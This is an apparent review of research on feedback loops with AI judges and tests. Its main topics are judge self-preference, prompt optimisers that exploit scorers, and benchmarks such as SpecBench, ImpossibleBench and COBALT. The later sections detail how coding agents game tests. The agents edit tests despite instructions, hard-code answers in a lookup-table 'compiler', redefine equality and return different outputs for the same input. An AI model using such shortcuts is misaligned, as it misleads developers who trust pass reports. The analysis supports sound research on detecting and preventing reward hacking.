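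A model's preference for its own writing can mislead a loop that starts from a person's draft, as the essay experiment did, or one that chooses among drafts by several models. It can also do harm if each revision moves closer to the model's usual style, as in the paraphrasing test. If one model wrote every draft and the preference were constant, it would not mislead the loop, because all the drafts would gain the same amount.

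### Reviewing in a fresh conversation

If the shared conversation inflates scores, a simple remedy is to open a new one and show the reviewer only the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added models from other companies as reviewers. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of planted errors that a reviewer found and the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

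| Reviewer | What it saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | The work only | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The work only | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | The work only | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The work only | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | The work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session, second review | The conversation and its first review | 21.7% |

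Review in a new session was significantly better than a second review in the old session, but not significantly better than a single review there. Song originally reported that the new session beat every alternative, but later found that this was true only in the first of three runs. Song also excluded one run of same-session reviews because there was no way to confirm that its records were unedited model output. With that run included, the new session would have been significantly better than all three alternatives.

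All the reviewers scored low, partly because the study counted a correct finding as an error if the fault had not been planted. The study also used Korean texts, and many of the new-session reviews in the first run were in English, which may have made it harder for the program to match them to the planted errors. A new session is easy to start and may help, particularly compared with asking for another review in the same conversation, but there is little evidence that it makes a large difference.

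### Using a different judge

GPT-5.4 had the highest score in the table, but its lead over Claude in a new session was not significant. The difference was clearer when reviews were combined. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two Claude reviews in separate new sessions. This gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using a different model. GPT-5.4 found 42.7 per cent alone, as many as the two Claude reviews combined, and the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews.

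The two models also missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the pair should have found about 64 per cent of the errors. Song cites work by Kim and colleagues in which, on one set of tests, two models chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. A different model therefore shares some of the generator's misreadings, though probably fewer than another copy of the generator would.

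The best reviewer also depended on the kind of work. On tutorials, every reviewer from another company had a higher F1 score (30.1 to 42.1 per cent) than Claude did under any condition (17.4 to 24.5 per cent). On code, Claude in a new session scored highest, at 40.7 per cent. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they are a good reason to compare reviewers on the actual task before choosing one.

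Models from one developer may share much of their training even when they have different names, so one is a doubtful substitute for an independent judge of another. Ansari and colleagues found that models ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than models outside the family did, although this gap includes each model's preference for its own answer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that handle images as well as text, found signs of preference among different models in the Qwen family.

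Several judges can also vote. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five judges from different families on checkable instructions. The panel was at least as accurate as each of its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Most of the benefit came from including good judges rather than from mixing families. A panel also takes much more compute, because every draft needs five verdicts.

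These remedies have so far had an easy test, because the reviewers and the panel assessed finished work that nobody had revised to raise its scores. In a loop, the generator would adapt to their comments and scores, and it could learn to exploit a different judge's errors as well. A better test would repeat the essay experiment with a judge from another model family, while human readers continue to mark every draft.

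## Prompts rewritten to please the scorer

A shortcut can do more harm when a feedback loop revises a prompt than when it revises a single essay, because the prompt stays in use. Suppose a company has a model check thousands of contracts with one prompt. To improve the prompt, it can run a prompt optimiser, a program that uses a model's feedback to rewrite the instructions given to a model. If the winning prompt contains a shortcut, the shortcut will affect every contract the model checks with it.

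Stored prompts have one advantage over trained weights. As Wahi points out, people can read a prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore an old one. But reading an instruction doesn't show how a model will respond to it on thousands of inputs, and a sensible-looking instruction can still make the model's work worse.

### How a prompt optimiser works

Most optimisers repeat some version of these steps:

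1. Run the model with the current prompt on a few examples and score its answers.
2. Collect the failures, along with the scorer's comments or the correct answers.
3. Ask a model to diagnose what went wrong.
4. Ask a model to edit the prompt in the light of the diagnosis.
5. Test the edited prompt on a separate set of validation examples, and keep it only if it beats the old one.

TextGrad, a widely used optimiser, treats the diagnosis as a "textual gradient". In ordinary machine learning, a gradient shows how to change each numerical parameter to reduce the error. TextGrad instead asks a model how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, then how the prompt should change to produce that answer. A third request applies the advice to the prompt. GEPA, another common optimiser, has a model study records of earlier runs and propose new instructions. It picks the next prompt to edit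 from a pool of prompts that no other prompt beats in every respect.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether the optimiser learns from each mistake, as the comparison with gradients suggests. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, arithmetic with made-up operators, and logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. In some runs they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones, and found no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks. Their tests could have missed a modest loss. Even a large loss had only about a 79 per cent chance of being detected in runs that skipped step 5, and a 12 per cent chance in the few runs that included it.

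Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that optimisers mostly add general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit a length limit. This advice helps regardless of which examples prompted it. A higher score after optimisation is therefore weak evidence that the optimiser learned anything from the particular failures, just as a repaired program is weak evidence that the error messages helped.

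Step 5 is also a weaker safeguard than one might expect. In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, testing a single edited prompt against the old one did not do significantly better than accepting every edit, but choosing the best of five edited prompts did. At least in that setting, most of the benefit came from having more candidates, which makes prompt optimisation partly a form of best-of-n selection. A prompt can then score well on validation for the wrong reasons, as happened in one of the best runs.

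### A prompt that ruled out the rarest answer

Each logic puzzle asked whether each of three people was telling the truth, and the possible answers were yes, no and unknown. "Unknown" was correct only when the clues did not determine the answer. Such cases were uncommon, and Claude was usually wrong when it answered "unknown".

One optimised prompt did especially well. Melcer and colleagues divided it into eight sections and tested it with each section removed, then with each section alone. The third section was responsible for the improvement. It stated that the puzzles always have definite answers and that being tempted to say "unknown" is a strong sign that more work is needed. Another part of the prompt stated that the people named in the question "ALWAYS have determinable truth values". Both claims are false.

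Melcer and colleagues traced the false claim to a mistake by the critic, which in this run was a second copy of the model that marked the answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude had answered "unknown" to every puzzle in a batch. For one puzzle, the critic replied that all three people were telling the truth, although the clues left one of them undetermined. The model writing the diagnosis accepted this and concluded that these puzzles are designed to have definite answers. At first the new prompt warned only against concluding "unknown" prematurely, but two edits later it came close to banning that answer.

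An invented example shows why a ban raises accuracy. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 30 of 100 puzzles about a single person, and is right on 6 of them. A ban costs those 6. If the model tosses a coin on the other 24, it gets about 12 right, so it gains 6 correct answers without reasoning any better. In general, let $w$ be the share of "unknown" answers that were right, and let $r$ be the chance of getting one of the others right when forced to choose. The ban pays if

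$$(1-w)\,r > w.$$

If the model guesses by coin toss, $r$ is one half, and the ban raises the score whenever fewer than a third of the "unknown" answers were right. If all three people's answers must be right, blind guessing succeeds only one time in eight, so the ban raises the score only when $w$ is below one ninth. But a model that has worked out some of the answers will succeed more often than one time in eight.

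Any gain that comes from "unknown" rarely being correct is a shortcut, because it doesn't depend on solving the puzzles. That gain would shrink or reverse on a set where "unknown" was often correct. But the third section also suggested legitimate methods for solving the puzzles, such as assuming that a person is lying and following the consequences. Melcer and colleagues kept or removed the whole section, so their experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Testing the prompt on a set with many unsolvable puzzles, and reporting accuracy separately for each kind of answer, would separate the two effects.

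A user whose puzzles will always come in the same proportions, and who considers all mistakes equally bad, might reasonably keep the ban on "unknown", but a user who relies on that answer as a warning that the evidence is insufficient should not. The ordinary validation set could not help either of them decide, because "unknown" is rare in it and the ban would therefore look like an improvement.

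Feedback that contained the correct answers had to allow for the cases where "unknown" was right. The resulting prompts usually gave softer and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches first. Claude often followed this advice only partly, gave up early and scored lower, so here a false instruction scored higher than a true one.

### Prompts stricter than the task

Optimisers can also raise a score by narrowing what the model may write. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) call this prompt hacking in *PrefPO*. They used a benchmark in which a program checks whether a response follows simple rules, such as having fewer than 300 words. Their test set contained 148 prompts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. For each prompt, an optimiser had 15 rounds to find a wording that GPT-4o would follow reliably.

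Singhal and colleagues developed PrefPO, a prompt optimiser. A model judges the outputs of two prompts against the rules, without seeing the prompts, then picks one set of outputs and explains the choice. In a separate request, a model rewrites the losing prompt. A variant called PrefPO-Minimal adds an instruction to make as few changes as possible. Singhal and colleagues compared both versions with TextGrad, using GPT-5 to rewrite the prompts for all three.

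Some of TextGrad's changes were large. It changed a requirement of at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. It also expanded a request for a poem about two people in a coffee shop, with a set last line, to 4,002 characters. The new version banned apostrophes, quotation marks and accented letters and told the model to check the code number of the final character.

To count such cases, GPT-4.1 read each prompt alongside the rules and voted three times on whether the prompt added needless restrictions on structure or format. The rate in the last column is a rough calculation that does not come from the paper.

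| Prompts | Passed all 20 attempts | Length compared with original | Flagged as hacks | Flagged if only length mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1 | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 75.7% | 2.2 times | 31% | 26% |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 4.7 times | 37% | 47% |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 14.7 times | 86% | 87% |

The detector flagged 19 of the original prompts, or 12.8 per cent. No optimiser had changed these prompts, so the figure gives an idea of how often the detector raises false alarms. One flagged prompt asked for business ideas for developing regions and added that the response should be in English, though the rules did not mention language. Singhal and colleagues treat this as an unavoidable grey area, but the detector was instructed to ignore restrictions that don't bear on the rules, so the flag looks like a plain mistake.

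If the detector caught every real hack and raised false alarms at the same rate everywhere, the corrected figures would be about 84 per cent for TextGrad and 28 per cent for PrefPO. But a constant false-alarm rate is doubtful, because the detector had to examine every line and a longer prompt gives it more lines to flag. The last column of the table shows the rates expected if each stretch of text as long as an original prompt had the same 12.8 per cent chance of a flag. On that assumption, length alone would produce a rate of 87 per cent for TextGrad, almost exactly the observed rate.

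The calculation shows that the flag rates alone can't distinguish an optimiser that exploits the rules from one that only writes longer prompts. The flags could still be correct despite the match. Most of the text that TextGrad added consisted of extra rules, and a longer prompt also has more room for real hacks. The detector's three votes were unanimous for 83 to 91 per cent of prompts, but a model can repeat the same mistake three times. Having people check a sample of flagged and unflagged prompts would give stronger evidence, but Singhal and colleagues did not do this for hacking.

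Some flagged prompts don't contain a shortcut. Telling a model to aim for 250 words when the limit is 300 is sensible, because models count words badly and a 250-word post is still what the user asked for. Banning accented letters from a poem is harder to defend, because it makes the program's check easier to pass but restricts the poem for no reason that matters to the reader. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions make responses worse, but they measured pass rates and prompt quality, not response quality.

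### Copying the judge's vocabulary

The clearest case of a prompt fitted to its judge comes from commercial use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimisers on agents that review contracts, check legal compliance and assess code. It is one author's account of an internal system that outsiders can't inspect. It covers ten sets of test cases, most with fewer than 20 cases, and all the models came from one unnamed family. Most figures come from a single run. Wahi's list of eleven kinds of failure is useful evidence that they happen, but it can't show how common they are.

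For the compliance checks, an agent decided whether a contract clause broke a policy and explained why. A judge then compared the explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms. The optimiser exploited this, without any hint in its instructions, by editing the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent's precision in identifying real problems did not change.

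By the definition used here, this is almost certainly a shortcut, because the same opening passage would help a poor explanation as much as a good one. The size of the effect is less certain. Wahi gives no case counts, but 65 is the only number of cases up to 100 that could produce both percentages, and none of the ten test sets has 65 cases. The two rates may therefore come from different groups of cases, such as 3 passes out of 13 and 12 out of 15. If so, some of the rise could reflect the change of cases.

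An agent can also fail because it words a correct explanation differently from the reviewer. In one case, both agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The agent's reason was that the contractor could not control the result, while the reviewer's was that this was the wrong type of contract for such a target. The judge failed the agent because its answer lacked a standard phrase. Each such failure pushes an optimiser towards adding standard phrases to the prompt.

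### Errors in the scoring program and the labels

The program that reads a judge's ratings may fail even when the judge works correctly. In an early prototype, Wahi's optimiser was improving a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One edit replaced the judge's marking scheme with a placeholder. Without the scheme, the judge wrote free-form prose that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program silently entered a 3 for each missing rating.

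This improved the score. The optimiser was set up to reduce the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings, and that distance fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. Suppose the reference ratings for three pieces of code are 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. Its average error is 1.33. Giving every piece a 3 reduces the error to 0.67, although a constant rating gives no information about the code. The selection step therefore promoted the ruined prompt, and only a person checking the results noticed. A scoring program that stopped with an error message, or counted unreadable ratings as failures, would have prevented this.

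The opposite error also occurred. An edit changed an agent's output from a single record to a list. The agent's findings were correct, but the scoring program crashed on the new format, so a good prompt could score zero. A third fault lay in the rule for checking quotations. The program compared the words the agent quoted ($A$) with the words the reviewer had marked ($B$) and required

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\ge 0.5.$$

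If a reviewer marks a 40-word passage and the agent quotes only the 15 words that matter, the ratio is 0.375 and the agent fails. Human reviewers considered such quotations correct. Optimising against this rule favours quoting more than necessary.

Errors in the reference labels did more damage. A program that turned reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as acceptable whenever a particular piece of text was missing, even if the comment described a violation. The agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked tax clauses required by local law, but the judge followed the wrong label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse. A better judge would not have prevented this, because the error was in the label.

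This result seems to conflict with the finding by Melcer and colleagues that wrong answers did little harm. The kind of error may explain the difference. Their wrong answers were arbitrary, such as a sum with a random number added to the result, and no sensible instruction would produce them. But an optimiser that mostly writes general advice can easily write the one-line instruction "Don't report missing tax clauses". Neither study tested this explanation.

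### Six attempts to improve the judge

Wahi tried to fix the judge that rated code, which tended to be lenient, by improving its instructions. The judge had given 4 out of 5 to a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, with a comment praising the error handling as defensive. Wahi revised the prompt in six rounds and compared the judge's ratings with reference scores for 54 code directories. The table shows exact agreement as counts, converted from the reported percentages.

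| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum score for code with one kind of memory leak | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to check the reasoning step by step | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum score for code with another kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 28 | 0.57 |

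Four rounds of better instructions did not help. The last change kept the same marking scheme and altered only the order of the output. A language model writes its output in sequence, so a judge that gives the score first can only justify it afterwards. Wahi concludes that a judge may not follow instructions but has to follow a fixed output order.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Wahi reports that the last change brought a gain of 9.3 percentage points, or five directories, over round 5, the worst of the six rounds. The gain since the start is only three directories. Even the gain of five is uncertain. If the order made no difference and only five results had changed, all five would go the same way about 6 per cent of the time, and a gain of five would be more likely to arise by chance if more results had changed. The fall in average error, from 0.72 to 0.57 points,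 is somewhat better evidence, since it also counts ratings that moved closer without matching exactly.

The reference scores are another reason for doubt, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A language model tuned to agree with them to within 0.3 points on average scored the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this puts a language model in the role the paper argues against.

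The same judge had matched the reference scores on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning. Wahi attributes the drop to 28 of 54 on the full set to overfitting on the small sample. If those 15 were the ones that people had scored, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, and some of the drop may come from the change in the source of the reference scores.

### Checks that can overrule the judge

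Wahi's main recommendation is to stop giving the judge the last word. In the revised system, one model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit to the prompt, and a third, the reviewer, reads the edit and accepts or rejects it. None of them can apply an edit or open files. A separate coordinating agent does that, and only after some simple mechanical checks, which reject an edit if it

- adds more than one worked example
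- changes more than two instructions (five when a larger reorganisation is necessary)
- directs the agent to read files, search or run commands
- breaks the prompt's structure or changes the required output format.

The system applies an edit only if it passes these checks and the reviewer accepts it. It then runs the test cases again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen. The checks take almost no compute. In the one run with full records, writing and reviewing the edits took about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases took about 45 million.

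Over roughly fifty rounds of editing, Wahi counts 13 rejections.

| Reason | Number | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate fell | 6 | Running the test cases again |
| Edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 | Mechanical check |
| Too many worked examples | 2 | Mechanical check |
| Marking scheme replaced by a placeholder | 1 | See below |
| Agent passed a canary case, which no honest attempt can pass | 1 | Its suspicious success |

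The total overstates what the mechanical checks achieved. The six edits that lowered the pass rate had already satisfied both the checks and the reviewer, and one of them cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Elsewhere in the paper, Wahi writes that the system promoted the placeholder edit, which ruined the code judge, and that a human audit caught it. That leaves five clear rejections by the mechanical checks. Two of those happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one, so those edits may have been harmless.

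The limits on size are also looser than they look, because a single edit can replace a large block of text and many small edits can add up, as Wahi notes in the comparison of prompts with other ways of optimising. When the reviewer rejects an edit, the optimiser can try twice more with the earlier objections still available, so an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only suit the reviewer better.

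A more serious gap is that the final test relies on the same scores the optimiser is trying to raise. The passage of standard terms needs one new instruction, calls for no files and keeps the output format, so it would pass every mechanical check. Rerunning the cases would then show a large improvement. Deleting the tax rules would also raise the pass rate, because the rerun uses the same wrong label. Only the reviewer, which is another language model, could stop either edit. For the standard terms, the useful evidence was the agent's precision in finding real problems, which the judge of explanations did not measure.

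Wahi also holds some cases back from the optimiser. On the largest set, with 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimising and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. Wahi considers this the system's best evidence that its improvements carry over to new cases, but the 10.5-point rise is a gain of only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged prompt could move a result by one. Held-back cases can reveal a prompt that has memorised its examples, but if the same judge marks them, the passage of standard terms will raise their scores too, however many cases are held back.

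## Programs that pass the tests without doing the task

A coding agent can raise its pass rate without doing the task by handling only the tested cases or by changing the tests. Tests cover only part of what a program should do, and the agent can usually read them. Feedback from tests seems safer than a judge's rating because a test compares the program's output with an expected value, and a persuasive explanation can't change the result.

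Programs that pass the tests without doing the task matter more as agents write more code than anyone can review. A developer who receives 20,000 lines may have little evidence that the code works except a report that all the tests passed.

### Testing the parts and the whole

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading such a report can be. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task has a written specification, some starter code and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests and revise its program, but it never sees the hidden tests.

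The visible tests check features one at a time. For a database, they check that a query can join two tables, group rows or filter groups. A hidden test combines these features, for example in one query that does all three. The specification states that people will use the program this way. The reference solution passes every test in both sets, so a perfect score is possible.

The measure is the proxy gap, with the share of hidden tests passed as the estimate of true quality:

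$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but a gap alone does not prove that the agent took a shortcut. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a zero gap does not prove that a program is good.

The study covered about 2,000 runs with three agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. An outer search program chose which version of the code the agent should work on next, using one of three strategies:

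- **Linear** always continues from the latest version.
- **Autoresearch** also works in a single line, but keeps the version with the best visible score.
- **AIDE** explores several branches and expands the one with the best visible score.

Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, while hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden scores were roughly 43 to 48 points below its visible scores under all three strategies. No strategy was best for every agent. With Codex, AIDE produced the highest hidden scores, but with OpenCode it produced the largest gap between visible and hidden scores.

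### Larger programs, longer searches and richer tests

Larger programs had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the value that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The line rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, or about 50 points over the benchmark's full range. The paper's abstract gives 28 points as the growth in the gap and doesn't mention the percentile. The worst-case gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

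Their explanation is that as a program grows, the number of possible interactions between its features grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190.

Sparse testing may also be part of the cause. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, so there is roughly one visible test per 100 lines of reference solution in the short tasks and one per 840 in the long ones. The gap might grow less if the number of tests increased in proportion to the code, but the experiment can't separate the effect of sparse testing from that of code length.

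Letting the agents work for longer did not close the gap. The average gap over the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The 90th percentile often rose as well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that later steps fix particular features without improving the code that features share.

An obvious remedy is to add combined tests to the visible set. The results were mixed:

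- On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points. This task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth 9 points and the improvement amounts to about three tests.
- On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points.
- On several other tasks, it barely changed.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the compiler agent struggled because the extra tests placed conflicting requirements on closely connected code. But failing more visible tests lowers the visible score, which by itself narrows the gap between the visible and hidden scores. If their explanation is right, the hidden score must have fallen even further than the visible one. Readers can't tell this from the size of the gap, so a study that adds visible tests needs to report both pass rates.

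### A compiler that stored the answers

Codex took an extreme shortcut in one run on the C compiler task. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines. Its own compiler looked up each program it received in the table and produced instructions that printed the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

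Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Codex also wrote the lookup table, but AIDE's search selected it as the final result because its visible score was higher. Best-of-n selection can similarly pick a rare output that the judge badly overrates.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
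|---|---|---|---|
| "Compiler" with stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with a separate handler for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Compiler written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. In the database shown in the table, the code for grouping rows could not recognise a column that came from joining two tables. Each piece of code looks reasonable, and the agent may have been trying to do the whole task, but the pieces earned the visible score of a finished database.

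Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line compiler in the last row separately from this benchmark, with people supervising and a standard suite of over 900 C programs as its tests. Nearly all its failures on the hidden tests involved invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. It accepted these programs, which a C compiler should reject, because the suite had checked only that valid programs run correctly.

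This case also weakens the claim that the hidden tests only combine features from the visible ones. Of the 299 hidden tests for the compiler task, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, whereas the visible tests check individual features of the language. An agent that ignored invalid programs but did everything else perfectly would have a gap of 20 points. The median gap for agents using AIDE on this task was 55 points, so failing to reject invalid programs can explain only part of the gap.

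### When the tests contradict the task

A program that meets the specification can pass every test in SpecBench, but not in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). *ImpossibleBench* took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and used Claude Sonnet 4 to change the tests so that they contradicted the specification. A pass therefore indicates a shortcut, because an agent that follows the specification must fail.

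ImpossibleBench makes two versions of each task. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test to a wrong one. In one example, a function must count the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions, and the test expects 3 when the correct count is 2. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different result from the same input, so no ordinary function can pass both tests.

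Of the tasks, 103 were programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 were real bug reports from open-source projects in SWE-bench. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues removed any task where the original correct fix or an empty change passed the altered tests. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten attempts, and they were told which tests had failed. Their instructions put the specification first, forbade changes to the tests and told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

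Many agents passed anyway. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, o3 passed 49 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent, while the older GPT-4.1 rarely passed. Rates were much lower on contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the one-off version, or three tasks. Zhong and colleagues did not check the altered contest tests for mistakes, so a few faulty tests could account for that rate.

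The agents used four main methods:

- They edited the tests despite the instruction not to.
- They wrote special cases for the exact inputs in the tests.
- They redefined what "equal" means. In one task, GPT-5 created an error code that counts as equal to any text, so the code passed tests that expected two different values.
- They made the program keep track of earlier calls, so that it returned different results for the same input.

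Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their passes on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

Some passes are less clearly cheating. In a task about a database connection, the specification required the agent to stop using outdated option names, but the altered test gave priority to an outdated name. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, but the code is a shortcut under the definition used here in either case.

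### Prompts, test access and a way to stop

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On the conflicting contest tasks, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the prompt asked them to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which no agent could honestly do. Their rates were also above 85 per cent when the prompt asked only for a function that followed the specification, so the cheating did not depend on the request to pass all the tests. When the prompt told the agent to stop and explain any faulty test, the rate fell to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3.

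The strict wording helped less on SWE-bench. Giving the agents an explicit way to stop the run, by submitting a particular phrase to ask for human help, was more effective for the OpenAI models. The table gives the share of conflicting SWE-bench tasks that each agent passed.

| Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser prompt | 66% | – | 55% |
| Strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
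| Strict prompt and a way to stop | 9% | 12% | Much smaller fall |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, since an agent can't fit its program to a result it doesn't know. But it also reduced the agents' success on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that success and stopped the agents from editing them. This worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing special cases or redefining equality.

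Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the models' average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, and their average cheating rate on the conflicting version from 33 to 38 per cent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The large effects of prompt wording and of giving the model a way to stop are more useful, because a developer can easily test both on any new model.

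### Giving up a correct program

Wrong tests can do harm even when the agent can't edit them and isn't trying to get round them. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each. For example, if the correct outputs for two inputs were 3 and 7, the tests now expected 7 and 3. The other visible tests stayed correct, as did the hidden tests used to measure true quality.

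After each attempt, the model saw one visible test that its program had failed, then wrote a new version. A correct program fails both swapped tests, so the model has to keep it despite feedback that seems to show a bug.

None of the six models (two open models with 8 billion parameters, the same two after further training, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) managed this reliably. All of them solved fewer problems after revising than on the first attempt, and for most the largest drop came after the first piece of feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse with each round, although it improved steadily on the same kind of problem when the tests were correct.

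Chen and colleagues divided the harmful changes into three kinds. Some programs contained the wrong answer as a special case, and others had their general logic changed to fit the swapped test. In the third kind, called semantic drifting, the program solved a different problem or broke one of the original constraints. GPT-5 did most of the sorting, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples. Semantic drifting accounted for 40 to 70 per cent of the harmful changes for most models, and special cases were relatively rare.

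Drifting is closer to a mistake than to cheating. A failed test usually means the program is wrong, so a model may reasonably reconsider its reading of the problem. It could avoid drifting by working out the expected output from the problem statement before changing anything. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite failure in *Feedback Friction*, where models kept wrong answers despite accurate feedback.

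GPT-5 made more harmful changes than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (879 against 698), but they affected fewer problems (30 against 57). GPT-5 tended to satisfy whichever test it had seen last, so it often undid a bad change when a correct test appeared, while Claude's errors accumulated. Counting bad edits would therefore make GPT-5 look worse, although it solved more of the problems.

Training on similar cases helped. The researchers ran programs that a model had already written against swapped tests and added the misleading results to the training data. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B, one of the 8-billion-parameter models, on the 184 problems.

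| Training | Solved at first attempt | Solved after the last revision | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests only | 47.0% | 41.4% | 855 |
| Correct and swapped tests | 47.7% | 50.5% | 85 |

The model had made 229 harmful changes without either kind of training, so training on correct tests alone had made it more likely to follow bad feedback. Including swapped tests reversed this, but the model did slightly worse on a separate set of contest problems whose tests were correct. Chen and colleagues think it had become too reluctant to accept feedback on hard or unfamiliar problems. Drifting remained the most common failure, accounting for 64 of the 85 harmful changes.

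### Why stronger models look both better and worse

Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps on SpecBench, while Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench. These results are compatible because the benchmarks measure different things.

Suppose a model completes a task honestly with probability $h$. If it can't, it passes the visible tests by a shortcut with probability $s$. On an ordinary task, the chance of a shortcut is

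$$(1-h)\,s.$$

On an impossible task, $h$ is zero, so the chance is simply $s$. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Completes an ordinary task honestly ($h$) | 30% | 80% |
| Takes a shortcut when it can't ($s$) | 40% | 60% |
| Shortcuts on ordinary tasks | 28% | 12% |
| Shortcuts on impossible tasks | 40% | 60% |

The stronger model is better at both building programs and finding ways around the tests. It seldom needs a shortcut on ordinary tasks, so its overall shortcut rate is lower. Most SpecBench gaps came from features that did not work together, and a more skilled model makes fewer of these errors.

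Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, which supports the idea that cheating takes skill. If agents had cheated mainly because a task was too difficult, the pattern would have been the reverse. The researchers suggest that on a complicated task an agent has to understand the code even to cheat.

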